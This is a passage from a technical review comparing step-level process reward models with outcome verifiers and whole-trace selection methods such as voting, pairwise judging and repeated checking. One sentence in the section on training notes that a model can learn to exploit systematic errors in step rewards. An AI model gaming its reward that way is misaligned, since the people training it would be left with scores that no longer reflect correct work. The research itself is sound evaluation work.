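| Generative PRM | Critiques whose step verdicts all match the labels | Probability of "yes" after step verdicts, stopping at the first failure |

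In mathematics, they trained all four verifiers on the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released. The classifier PRM was better than the classifier ORM at choosing among 16 solutions per problem on GSM8K and MATH, and the smaller of two classifier ORMs did worse than a majority vote. Both generative verifiers beat the classifiers, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

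The result for classifiers probably overstates the value of step scoring. Only about 14% of the solutions in that dataset are correct, compared with 73% of the steps, so the ORM had few positive examples. For this reason, Lightman and colleagues chose not to train their own ORM on those solutions alone.

Lee and colleagues ran the wider test on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 domains, including law, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the steps, and the verifiers had 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each verifier chose among 16 traces.

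| Model that wrote the traces | Majority vote | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

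The generative ORM scored highest every time, by 2.0 to 5.0 points. The two classifiers scored within a point of each other, so step labels no longer gave the advantage they had in mathematics. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive. That is fair compared with the generative ORM but too harsh compared with the classifiers, since the generative PRM beat both of them on traces by Gemma and the larger Llama.

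The generative ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both generative verifiers clearly beat the classifiers on medical and legal exams. The generative ORM led on SmolLM3's traces and roughly tied with the generative PRM on Gemma's.

The generative ORM's main drawback is that it took 0.057 seconds per trace, over 100 times as long as a classifier, because it wrote ten critiques of each one. Using that extra computation on more traces might not have helped the classifiers much, though. With Llama-3.1-8B, going from 8 traces to 16 raised the classifier ORM's accuracy by less than a point, to 64.9%, while the generative ORM reached 67.6% with 8.

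"Outcome" is a slightly misleading name for this verifier, because its prompt also instructs it to check the solution step by step. It can find a mistake and still accept the trace when a later step corrects it. The generative PRM checks the same steps but must reject the trace if any step fails.

### Traces that go wrong and recover

Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of ProcessBench traces contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer. Both kinds of PRM were especially poor at accepting these traces. As model size increased, ORMs handled them better and PRMs handled them worse.

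A PRM's training explains much of this. Developers usually assume that nothing after a mistake is right, so they train the PRM only on steps up to the first wrong one. Suppose a PRM scores four steps 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.97, because the second contains a slip that the third corrects. No later step can raise the lowest score above 0.10.

Using only the last step's score did slightly worse overall than using the minimum, although it would appear to solve the problem. On SmolLM3's traces, for example, it gave 58.6%, compared with 60.3% for the minimum. The classifier had never learned what to output after a mistake, so its scores for later steps may have been unreliable.

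An ORM could do well on recovered traces just by recognising the right answer. To check this, Lee and colleagues replaced the steps before the ending with steps from other traces. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and more so for the larger ones, so they were using the intermediate reasoning.

The 15.3% figure includes every trace with a wrong step and a right answer, whether the model recovered from the mistake or reached the answer by luck without detecting it. All of these traces count as correct in the test, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

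Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had instead counted a verifier as successful when it found the mistake in such a trace. Which standard is right depends on the task. If only the answer matters, rejecting the trace discards a correct answer. In a proof or a worked example for students, rejecting it may be what the user wants. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly calculates that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but writes that "there are 2 days in a day".

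### More steps, more chances to fail a good trace

Step scoring can also reject a trace with no mistakes, because false rejections add up over the steps, as in a pruning search. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of good steps, independently of one another, and the rule is to reject any trace with a failed step. The rule then rejects a correct 30-step trace with probability $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%, compared with about 10% for a correct five-step trace.

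A judge that gives one verdict per trace could wrongly reject 10% of correct traces and still do much better than the step judge on a 30-step trace. To match it, the step judge would have to wrongly reject no more than 0.35% of correct steps.

Best-of-N can still select a correct trace despite many of these false alarms. If eight of 16 traces are correct and each has 30 steps, the chance of rejecting all eight correct ones is about 0.2%. The rule does the most harm on hard problems, where perhaps one trace in 16 is correct and a single false alarm rejects it.

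Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about scores. They write the true probability that a trace of $T$ steps is correct as $\prod_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is right if all the earlier ones are. A PRM estimates each factor as $\hat u_t$ and multiplies the estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the trace's log score is

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log\hat u_t-\log u_t\right).$$

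Each term has a systematic part and a random part. The proof makes three assumptions about the random parts:

- Their average variance is at least $\sigma^2$.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated.
- Errors closer together can partly cancel out, but their covariance is never below $-\rho$, and $\sigma^2>2k\rho$.

The individual variances add up to at least $\sigma^2T$. There are at most $kT$ pairs of nearby steps, so cancellation can remove at most $2k\rho T$. Systematic errors can only add to the expected squared error, which gives

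$$\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\ge(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

For example, if $\sigma=0.1$ and the errors are uncorrelated, the typical error in the log score is at least 0.3 for nine steps and 0.6 for 36. The trace's estimated probability is then typically off by a factor of at least 1.35 for nine steps and 1.8 for 36. A generative PRM has the same bound with $\tau^2$ added to $\sigma^2$, because sampling a critique adds noise at each step. Averaging many critiques does not remove the problem, since another theorem gives a lower bound on the averaged score's error that also grows with length.

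For an ORM, let $\epsilon$ be the error in its log score. If its random part has variance of at most $\tau_{\text{orm}}^2$ and its systematic part has a mean square of $\beta_{\text{orm}}^2$, then

$$\mathbb E[\epsilon^2]\le\tau_{\text{orm}}^2+\beta_{\text{orm}}^2.$$

$T$ is absent from this bound only because Lee and colleagues assume that an ORM's errors don't grow with length, but a long trace could easily be harder to judge as a whole too. The theorems also assume that a correct ending means every step was correct, which excludes the recovered traces. And they concern products of step scores, whereas the main experiments used the minimum. I would treat the theorems as an account of how step scores can go wrong on long traces, rather than as proof that ORMs avoid the problem.

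The data on length give the account some support. Lee and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro traces into eight groups by number of steps, with one or two steps in the shortest group and 14 to 162 in the longest. As traces got longer, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

They also correlated the average trace length in each domain with how much a verifier improved on a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the classifier PRM, 0.32 for the classifier ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 domains, a correlation needs to be about 0.53 in size to be statistically significant, so only the generative PRM's clearly differs from zero. Domains with long traces also differ in other ways, such as how much calculation they involve.

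### Noisy labels and missing long traces

Outside mathematics, human step labels are rare because paying lawyers or doctors to mark long solutions is expensive. A language model usually labels the steps instead, and it makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues simulated these mistakes by flipping some of the human step labels in the mathematics data. The classifier PRM's performance was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, and the generative PRM's was less so.

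They then tried to improve the MMLU-Pro labels by replacing about 60% of them with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On traces by Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy by 1.0 points for the classifier PRM and 0.6 points for the generative PRM. The generative ORM was still more than three points ahead of both. If the new labels were better, label noise explains only a small part of the ORM's lead.

The generative PRM was also at a disadvantage because more of its training data was filtered out. A training critique was kept only if every step verdict up to the first mistake matched the labels, so a long critique had more chances to fail. Only 28% of the PRM's critiques passed, compared with 51% for the generative ORM, which had to match a single label. In engineering, 13.5% of the PRM's critiques passed.

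The filter therefore removed many of the long traces that the generative PRM should have learned from. Lee and colleagues measured how much the training and test traces differed in length using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from a trace to make the two sets match. The distance was 3.1 for the generative PRM and 0.5 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM also tended to gain less over a majority vote in domains with a larger mismatch, with a correlation of −0.63.

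A looser filter reduced the mismatch by about a third, to 2.0, but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Missing long traces may still be part of the explanation, but this experiment suggests that restoring some of them isn't enough. The requirement to reject a trace after its first failed step may matter more, and neither change affected it.

Lee and colleagues recommend a classifier PRM when traces are short, step labels are clean and answers have to be fast. For long traces or mixed subjects, they recommend a generative ORM if resources allow. They trained only a small set of added weights in each verifier and gave the verifiers no tools, so the ranking could change with fuller training or access to a calculator.

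### Tying step scores to the outcome

One reply is that these are faults of particular PRMs, and that a verifier can score steps without treating each one as a separate test. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling. Their verifier estimates $h(t)$, the probability that a trace goes irreversibly wrong at step $t$ if it hasn't already done so. The score of the whole trace is the probability that this never happens:

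$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

"Irreversibly wrong" means the trace can no longer lead to the correct answer. A mistake that the model later corrects doesn't count, so a trace with only corrected mistakes is a positive example throughout.

Training also acts on the product $S(T)$, as well as on the separate steps. It raises $S(T)$ for traces with the right answer and lowers it for traces with a wrong one. For a wrong answer, it also raises the probability that the trace went wrong at the labelled step. If a correct 30-step trace has a total score of only 0.55, training lowers its step risks to raise the total. A total of 0.9 requires an average risk of about 0.35% per step, the same rate as in the earlier example.

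Training on the total score could prevent some of the growth in error that Lee and colleagues describe, because it favors errors that offset one another, even when they are far apart in the trace. Their theorem assumes that such distant errors are uncorrelated.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained their verifier and several others on the same rollout-labelled Math-Shepherd solutions. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 with 8 and 128 traces. PQM is a PRM trained to rank the steps within a trace.

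| Verifier | Qwen2.5-3B, 8 traces | Qwen2.5-3B, 128 traces | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 traces | Llama-3.1-8B, 128 traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORM | 51.6 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.2 | 54.6 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| PQM | 53.2 | 55.8 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| Conditional model | 53.0 | 56.6 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

With 128 traces, the conditional model did best of the verifiers, but it led the ordinary PRM by only 10 problems with Qwen and 15 with Llama. With 8 traces, another verifier beat it for both Qwen and Llama. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, the conditional model with 128 traces led the ordinary PRM by 2.0 points with Qwen and trailed it by 0.4 with Llama.

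The ORM's accuracy fell in both cases as the number of traces grew, which suggests that larger samples contained more wrong traces with inflated scores. The ordinary PRM beat the ORM in all 20 of the paper's best-of-N comparisons, even though its step labels came from rollouts. This matches the results of Lightman and colleagues and the classifier results of Lee and colleagues in mathematics.

Conditional scoring therefore resolves the objection about recovered traces in principle, and it improved results modestly in tests. Those tests used mathematics problems with fairly short solutions, so they don't show whether it would help with long traces in law or engineering, where the ordinary PRM lost its advantage.

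### Tool-using agents and training

Step scoring seems well suited to agents that use tools. One wrong call to a database or a booking system can spoil everything that follows, and a failed outcome doesn't show which call caused it.

In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether verifiers can recognise an agent's wrong action. Each of the 984 cases contains the agent's history so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Some of the wrong actions come from agents that departed from a known good run at a single step. Others come from complete failed runs, in which a language model found the first mistake and proposed a correction.

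Many of the open models and general PRMs struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, when random guessing would score 50%. The PRMs had been trained on mathematics or web browsing, and this training didn't transfer well to other tools. Li, Yao and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter verifiers on tool use, and these did much better. The two trained to imitate labelled examples lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task, while one trained with reinforcement learning still did well.

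These are choices between two actions at one point in a run. Accuracy on them doesn't show whether combining such judgements works better than a single judgement of the result, which a developer would need to know to choose among complete runs.

Several 2026 studies report that process rewards work better than outcome rewards for training the model that writes the solutions. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained with step rewards alone solved 63.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards alone and 33.1% before training. A mixture of 10% step rewards and 90% outcome rewards, by weight, reached only 49.3%, which was worse than outcome rewards alone.

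*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents that analyse data. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's choices became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. With process rewards, it kept exploring and improving, and the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded also rose. Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage in 2022. Their final-answer error rate was 12.7% after training with an ORM and 12.9% with a PRM.

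In training, step rewards show the model which parts of a solution to repeat. Random errors in the scores can average out over many examples, whereas in best-of-N a single inflated score can decide the answer. Systematic errors don't average out in training, however, and a model can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore aims to add step scores to training without losing the reliability of checked final answers.

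## Experiments on selecting among complete traces

A developer can also choose among complete traces without training a reward model, by counting their final answers or having a language model judge them. Waiting for complete traces gives mistakes time to produce visible consequences, and it lets a program count the final answers or a judge compare solutions side by side. A bad judgement also affects only one choice, so errors don't compound as they do over repeated pruning.

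*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of comparison with a competition problem. The problem gives three equations in positive numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ and asks for the smallest possible value of $xyz$. The equations have two solutions, with products of 576 and 1/576. Many traces assumed at the start that all three numbers were greater than 1, which rules out the smaller product.

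gpt-oss-20b rated one of these wrong traces 20 times without other traces present and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of those ratings. When it rated the same trace in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings. In one of these groups, another trace had answered 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, rechecked the problem and found that nothing required the numbers to exceed 1.

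Counting answers would not have helped here. Of 128 traces, 45 had the right answer and 67 had the same wrong one.

### When a majority vote works

With enough traces, a majority vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over 25 traces is right more than 90% of the time.

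In the problem above, 35% of the traces were right and 52% shared one wrong answer. At those rates, a vote over 25 traces is right about 18% of the time, and a vote over 100 traces about 3%. Adding votes therefore raises accuracy on some problems and lowers it on others, so average accuracy over a mixed set can rise and then fall. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists this among the known limits of voting.

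Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, tested voting with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a budget of 160 generations per problem. Voting raised accuracy from 43.9% to 68.3% on 30 problems from AIME 2025, but only from 27.2% to 35.0% on 30 problems from HMMT, a harder student competition. With this many votes, the accuracy after voting is close to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

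The same experiment also tested having the model accept or reject its own complete traces, with a matched budget. This method scored 48.2% on AIME and 32.8% on HMMT. On AIME, counting answers worked far better than this method.

Voting isn't an option for most programming problems, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Something then has to judge them.

### Comparing solutions in pairs

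A model that rates its solutions one at a time often gives top marks to most of them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem where only 4 of the model's 16 solutions were correct, but it gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10. The program selected using these ratings was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the solutions in pairs, it chose a faster program that was correct.

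Their method, V1, resembles a Swiss chess tournament.

1. Pair the solutions at random, and have the model that wrote them rate both members of each pair from 1 to 10.
2. Weight each result by the difference in ratings, so a 9–3 win counts for more than a 6–5 win.
3. Once every solution has had a minimum number of comparisons, pair solutions with similar records that haven't met yet.
4. When the budget runs out, return the solution with the best weighted record.

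With 16 solutions per problem, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, was 73.3% using V1, compared with 66.1% using separate ratings. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 real software issues. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, choosing by separate ratings resolved 28.3%, and choosing by paired comparisons resolved 33.3%. The largest headline gain was 10 points on HMMT, which amounts to three problems.

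Some of this advantage may come from breaking ties. When a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and an ordinary judge keeps only the most probable one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average all the possible scores, weighted by probability. If one solution has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another has a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, an ordinary judge would give both a 5, but their averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

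Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the same correct and incorrect attempts at a database task 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. It preferred the correct attempt 69 times with averaged scores and 77 times with a 20-point scale. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times, so the real improvement is smaller than the increase from 12.

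The full method repeats each judgement, scores three criteria separately, and compares every candidate with a few of the strongest. The table shows how much this improved results on two agent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

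The method recovered 38% of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. For SWE-bench, the three attempts came from three different models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 76.8% on its own. Selecting among the attempts improved on that score by 1.4 points. In both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the attempts, none of which were its own. Some came from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

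### What repeated judging can fix

An obvious way to use more compute on selection is to repeat each judgement and average the results. Buvanesh and colleagues tested how much this helps. They had gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B each write 128 solutions to every problem in three sets (HMMT, LiveCodeBench programming problems and puzzle games) and then judge their own solutions.

The measure is ranking error. Among all pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, it is the share in which the incorrect one scores at least as high. Ratings vary between runs, so each pair has some probability $p$ of being ranked in the wrong order.

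Let $Z$ be 1 when a pair comes out wrong and 0 when it comes out right. The average of $Z$ is $p$. Because $Z$ is only ever 0 or 1, $Z^2$ equals $Z$, so the average of $Z^2$ is also $p$. The variance of $Z$ is the average of $Z^2$ minus the square of the average of $Z$, or $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. Rearranging gives

$$p=\underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the average result and the ideal result of zero. The second measures how inconsistent the judge is. The terms are 0.09 and 0.21 for $p=0.3$, and 0.49 and 0.21 for $p=0.7$. The judge is equally inconsistent about both pairs, but it usually gets the first right and the second wrong.

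If the noise in the scores is normally distributed and the judge's scores are averages over several ratings, the two pairs move in opposite directions.

| Ratings averaged | First pair: chance of error | Second pair: chance of error | Mean squared bias | Mean variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 6% | 94% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.50 | 0.004 |

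Averaging almost eliminates the first error and makes the second nearly certain. The total error across the two pairs stays at 50%, although the judge looks far more consistent after averaging.

Real pools contain more pairs of the first kind, so ranking error falls at first. The bias term also falls a little, even though the judge's underlying preferences haven't changed, because $p^2$ shrinks for pairs the judge usually gets right. The remaining error comes mostly from pairs it usually gets wrong.

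In the experiments, variance fell by 19% to 28% between 10 and 20 rounds of judging, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extended the fitted curve for variance and estimate that bias would reach 91% to 99% of the error as computation grows.

Even with the best scoring method tested, the accuracy of the selected answer levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct trace. A low ranking error doesn't guarantee a good choice from a large pool. If only one of 128 solutions is correct, a ranking error of 5% means that about six wrong ones score at least as high as the correct one. With V1 on LiveCodeBench, the gap grew from about 5 points with 8 solutions to 11 with 128, because accuracy rose only slightly while coverage rose faster.

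Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then judged summaries of them. Its accuracy levelled off 9 points below coverage, although the summaries may have left out details the judge needed. Better selection could help the newest models at least as much. On Terminal-Bench 4, coverage with five attempts exceeds single-attempt accuracy by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

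Self-evaluation of whole traces is therefore imperfect too. The model still prefers some of its wrong solutions however often it looks at them.

A different judge can help with these. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3.5-4B's programs, ranking error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%, though gpt-oss-20b is also the more capable model. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen on these programs, yet their judgments differed on 13.9% of pairs, so models of similar ability don't always make the same mistakes.

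### Scoring random groups

These results use a scoring method called SCORPIO, which shuffles the solutions, splits them into groups of four, and has the model rate all four in one response. It repeats this with new random groups, averages each solution's ratings, and returns the solution with the highest average. One round over 128 solutions takes 32 model calls, compared with 128 for separate ratings, so the same number of calls allows more rounds.

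SCORPIO's best accuracy on HMMT and the puzzle games was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the strongest alternative, either V1 or repeated separate ratings. It matched the alternative's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower cost. All three methods reached similar accuracy on LiveCodeBench. Raising the group size to eight increased bias on the programming problems, probably because comparing that many programs at once is harder.

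The two studies disagree about whether tournament pairings work better than random ones. Singh and colleagues found that V1's tournament pairings reached 76.3% on LiveCodeBench and random pairings 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs and found that random pairings gave a similar or lower ranking error. Tournament pairings produced less consistent rankings, probably because they match solutions with similar scores, which are harder to tell apart. But they had lower bias on LiveCodeBench, where Singh and colleagues found an advantage.

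SCORPIO can also score unfinished solutions. The model pauses every 2,048 tokens and estimates how likely each partial solution is to succeed within the remaining budget. The search drops the lowest-scoring quarter and continues with the rest, for up to four rounds. On LiveCodeBench, this version beat the best competing search by 10 points with gpt-oss-20b and 12 with Qwen3.5-4B. On AIME 2024, it roughly tied with DeepConf, which prunes traces whose token probabilities show low confidence. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points.

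This search prunes rarely and removes a small share of traces each time, which reduces the risk of losing every viable prefix. About 32% of the initial traces would survive four cuts. If 10 of 128 traces were going to succeed and the cuts were random, all 10 would be lost only about 2% of the time. A beam search that keeps one candidate in eight at every paragraph is much less tolerant of selection errors.

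However, the comparison doesn't show how much the pruning helps, because SCORPIO also chose the final answer, while the competing searches used their own selection rules. The paper doesn't report whether the search beats applying SCORPIO only to complete traces with the same amount of compute.

### Step scores with a vote at the end

Another way to limit the damage from step judgements is to let them influence the result only slightly and leave the final decision to a vote. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with two trained verifiers. One estimates the probability $V$ that a step is correct, and the other the probability $Q$ that the model will reach the right answer from that step.

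1. Sample a next step and accept it with probability $(VQ)^{\alpha}$.
2. If the method rejects the step, sample another, up to five in total.
3. If it rejects all five, pick one of them at random, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Continue until the trace is complete.
5. Write five traces independently in this way and take a majority vote.

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the verifiers' scores affect acceptance. For a step with $V=0.98$ and $Q=0.9$, the chance of acceptance is 88% when $\alpha=1$ and 28% when $\alpha=10$. If $Q$ is 0.6, the chances are 59% and 0.5%. A high $\alpha$ therefore strongly favours higher-scoring steps, but a low-scoring step can still be accepted.

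The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 7-billion-parameter verifiers. The average covers five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The verifiers' training data came from MATH, so the other four sets test them on unfamiliar material. The last column gives the estimated computation per MATH problem, in trillions of operations.

| Method | Average accuracy | MATH | CommonsenseQA | Computation |
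| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single trace | 47.9 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2 | 76.5 | 46.6 | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by $V$ | 59.4 | 80.5 | 49.8 | 253 |
| Beam search by $V$ | 46.0 | 77.4 | 31.1 | 339 |
| Beam search by $V$, then a vote | 57.0 | 78.4 | 46.7 | 340 |
| Beam search by $Q$, then a vote | 60.7 | 79.0 | 49.5 | 217 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, $\alpha=10$ | 63.1 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 290 |

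Beam search guided by step correctness did slightly worse on average than a single unguided trace, despite using over 100 times the computation. It did better on both sets of mathematics problems but worse on the science, common-sense and logic questions. Choosing the final answer by a vote among the finished traces, instead of taking the top-scoring trace, raised its average by 11 points. A large part of the harm therefore came from using the verifier's scores to make the final choice, and only part of it from pruning.

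Scoring by $Q$ also helped beam search, which supports the earlier distinction between a correct step and one that leads somewhere.

Verifier-guided self-consistency beat the weighted vote over 25 ordinary traces by 3.7 points while using a similar amount of computation. This is some of the best evidence that step scores can improve whole-trace selection. However, the plain majority vote needed less than a sixth of the computation, because the verifiers are much larger than the model that writes the solutions. Verifier-guided self-consistency also requires training a verifier for $Q$ on sampled continuations.

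### Writing new solutions from old ones

Selection can only return a trace that the model has already written. Recursive self-aggregation, which Venkatraman and colleagues proposed, has the model write new traces from the old ones. It starts with 16 solutions. In each round it draws 16 random sets of four, shows each set to the model and asks for an improved solution, which gives 16 solutions for the next round. After 10 rounds it returns one at random.

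Aggregation can work where a vote fails, because a trace with a wrong answer may contain a useful step. It scored 73.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 68.3% for voting, and 47.6% on HMMT, compared with 35.0%. Voting was slightly ahead on multiple-choice science questions, with 48.2% against 47.4%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, aggregation raised Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3%.

Aggregation shares a weakness with step-level search. Each round uses only the previous round's output, so a correct solution is lost if the model fails to reuse it. On LiveCodeBench, the pool's coverage fell by 6 to 8 points over the rounds.

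A larger pool starts with higher coverage, but it can end with lower accuracy. Venkatraman and colleagues saw small drops on two benchmarks and suggest that good ideas take more rounds to spread through a large pool. Buvanesh and colleagues found a bigger drop with gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, where going from 8 solutions to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points while using about 16 times the computation. Accuracy had levelled off by then, so extra rounds would probably not have closed the gap.

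In one failure they traced in detail, the task asked for a complete program and didn't allow external tool calls, but 5.8% of the first 128 responses attempted one anyway. The model copied these attempted calls from round to round until they appeared in 40% of the responses. When SCORPIO scored the pool after each round and kept only the better half, these responses almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

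### Checkers that accept wrong answers

The simplest way to use a checker is to keep sampling until a solution passes. This works well with an exact checker such as Lean, but unit tests and language models sometimes accept wrong solutions, and more sampling can't fix that.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Suppose each solution is correct with probability $p$, and the checker accepts correct solutions with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Sampling $N$ solutions and returning a random accepted one succeeds with probability

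$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

$s$ is the chance that the checker accepts a given solution. The fraction is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and the bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one solution. More samples bring the bracket closer to 1 but don't change the fraction, so the fraction is an upper limit. The following figures assume a checker that accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones.

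| Chance that one solution is correct | Success with 10 samples | Success with 100 samples | Ceiling | Coverage with 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 55% | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 17% | 17% | 63% |

The ceiling is lowest on hard problems, where repeated sampling would be most useful.

Stroebl and colleagues measured such ceilings on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. In many cases, a strong model's first attempt was right more often than a weak model's passing programs, so the weak model couldn't catch up no matter how many programs it sampled.

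Iyengar reports that wrong programs by GPT-4o passed the HumanEval tests 31% of the time, compared with only 1.5% for wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B. This looks like the opposite of the previous finding, but both can hold because weak models write many more wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

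Sampling for longer also makes a passing solution less trustworthy. Easy problems pass within a few attempts, so the solutions that pass late come mostly from hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) quantifies this effect. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions. If one solution in 10 passes, about 9% of the passing ones are wrong, but if only one in 50 passes, about half are.

If accepting a wrong program does harm, it can be best to stop after a few attempts even when computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in detail.

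Asking more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models and compared a single verdict with a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random. On the science questions in GPQA, the majority vote accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, which raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. On MATH500 it made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the majority vote accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judge did.

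Repeated verdicts can also fail by rejecting good work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a test on solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A language model judged each complete solution 16 times, and the researchers used 100 valid solutions to set a rejection threshold that would reject at most about 5% of valid work. At least two of these valid solutions were rejected all 16 times, so even a unanimous verdict wasn't enough to reject a solution, and all 58 invalid solutions in the test passed. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but rejected more valid ones. In a second method, the model voted on specific proposed errors instead of the whole solution. With a threshold set the same way, this method caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and rejected two of the 50 valid ones.

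## Observations of reasoning models and of systems that check steps

Reasoning models also judge their own steps without any outside search. Partway through a trace, a model may write that it should double-check a calculation, then redo it and carry on. The evidence suggests these checks help, though most change nothing.

### Checks inside a single trace

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps of long traces relate to one another. They split each trace into steps of about a sentence, gave each step one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning or reflection, and linked it to the earlier steps that it used, checked or contradicted. Four people first annotated 31 traces, with two people on each trace, and agreed closely. Language models then annotated 1,260 traces that five models had written on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate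 questions.

The traces averaged about 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a final answer. These counts don't show which kind of check is more useful, because a trace has almost 200 steps on average but only a few proposed answers.

When a model explicitly corrected an intermediate step, the original was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. The replacement contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original. Many of the original steps were apparently valid, so some corrections may have changed the approach rather than fixed an error.

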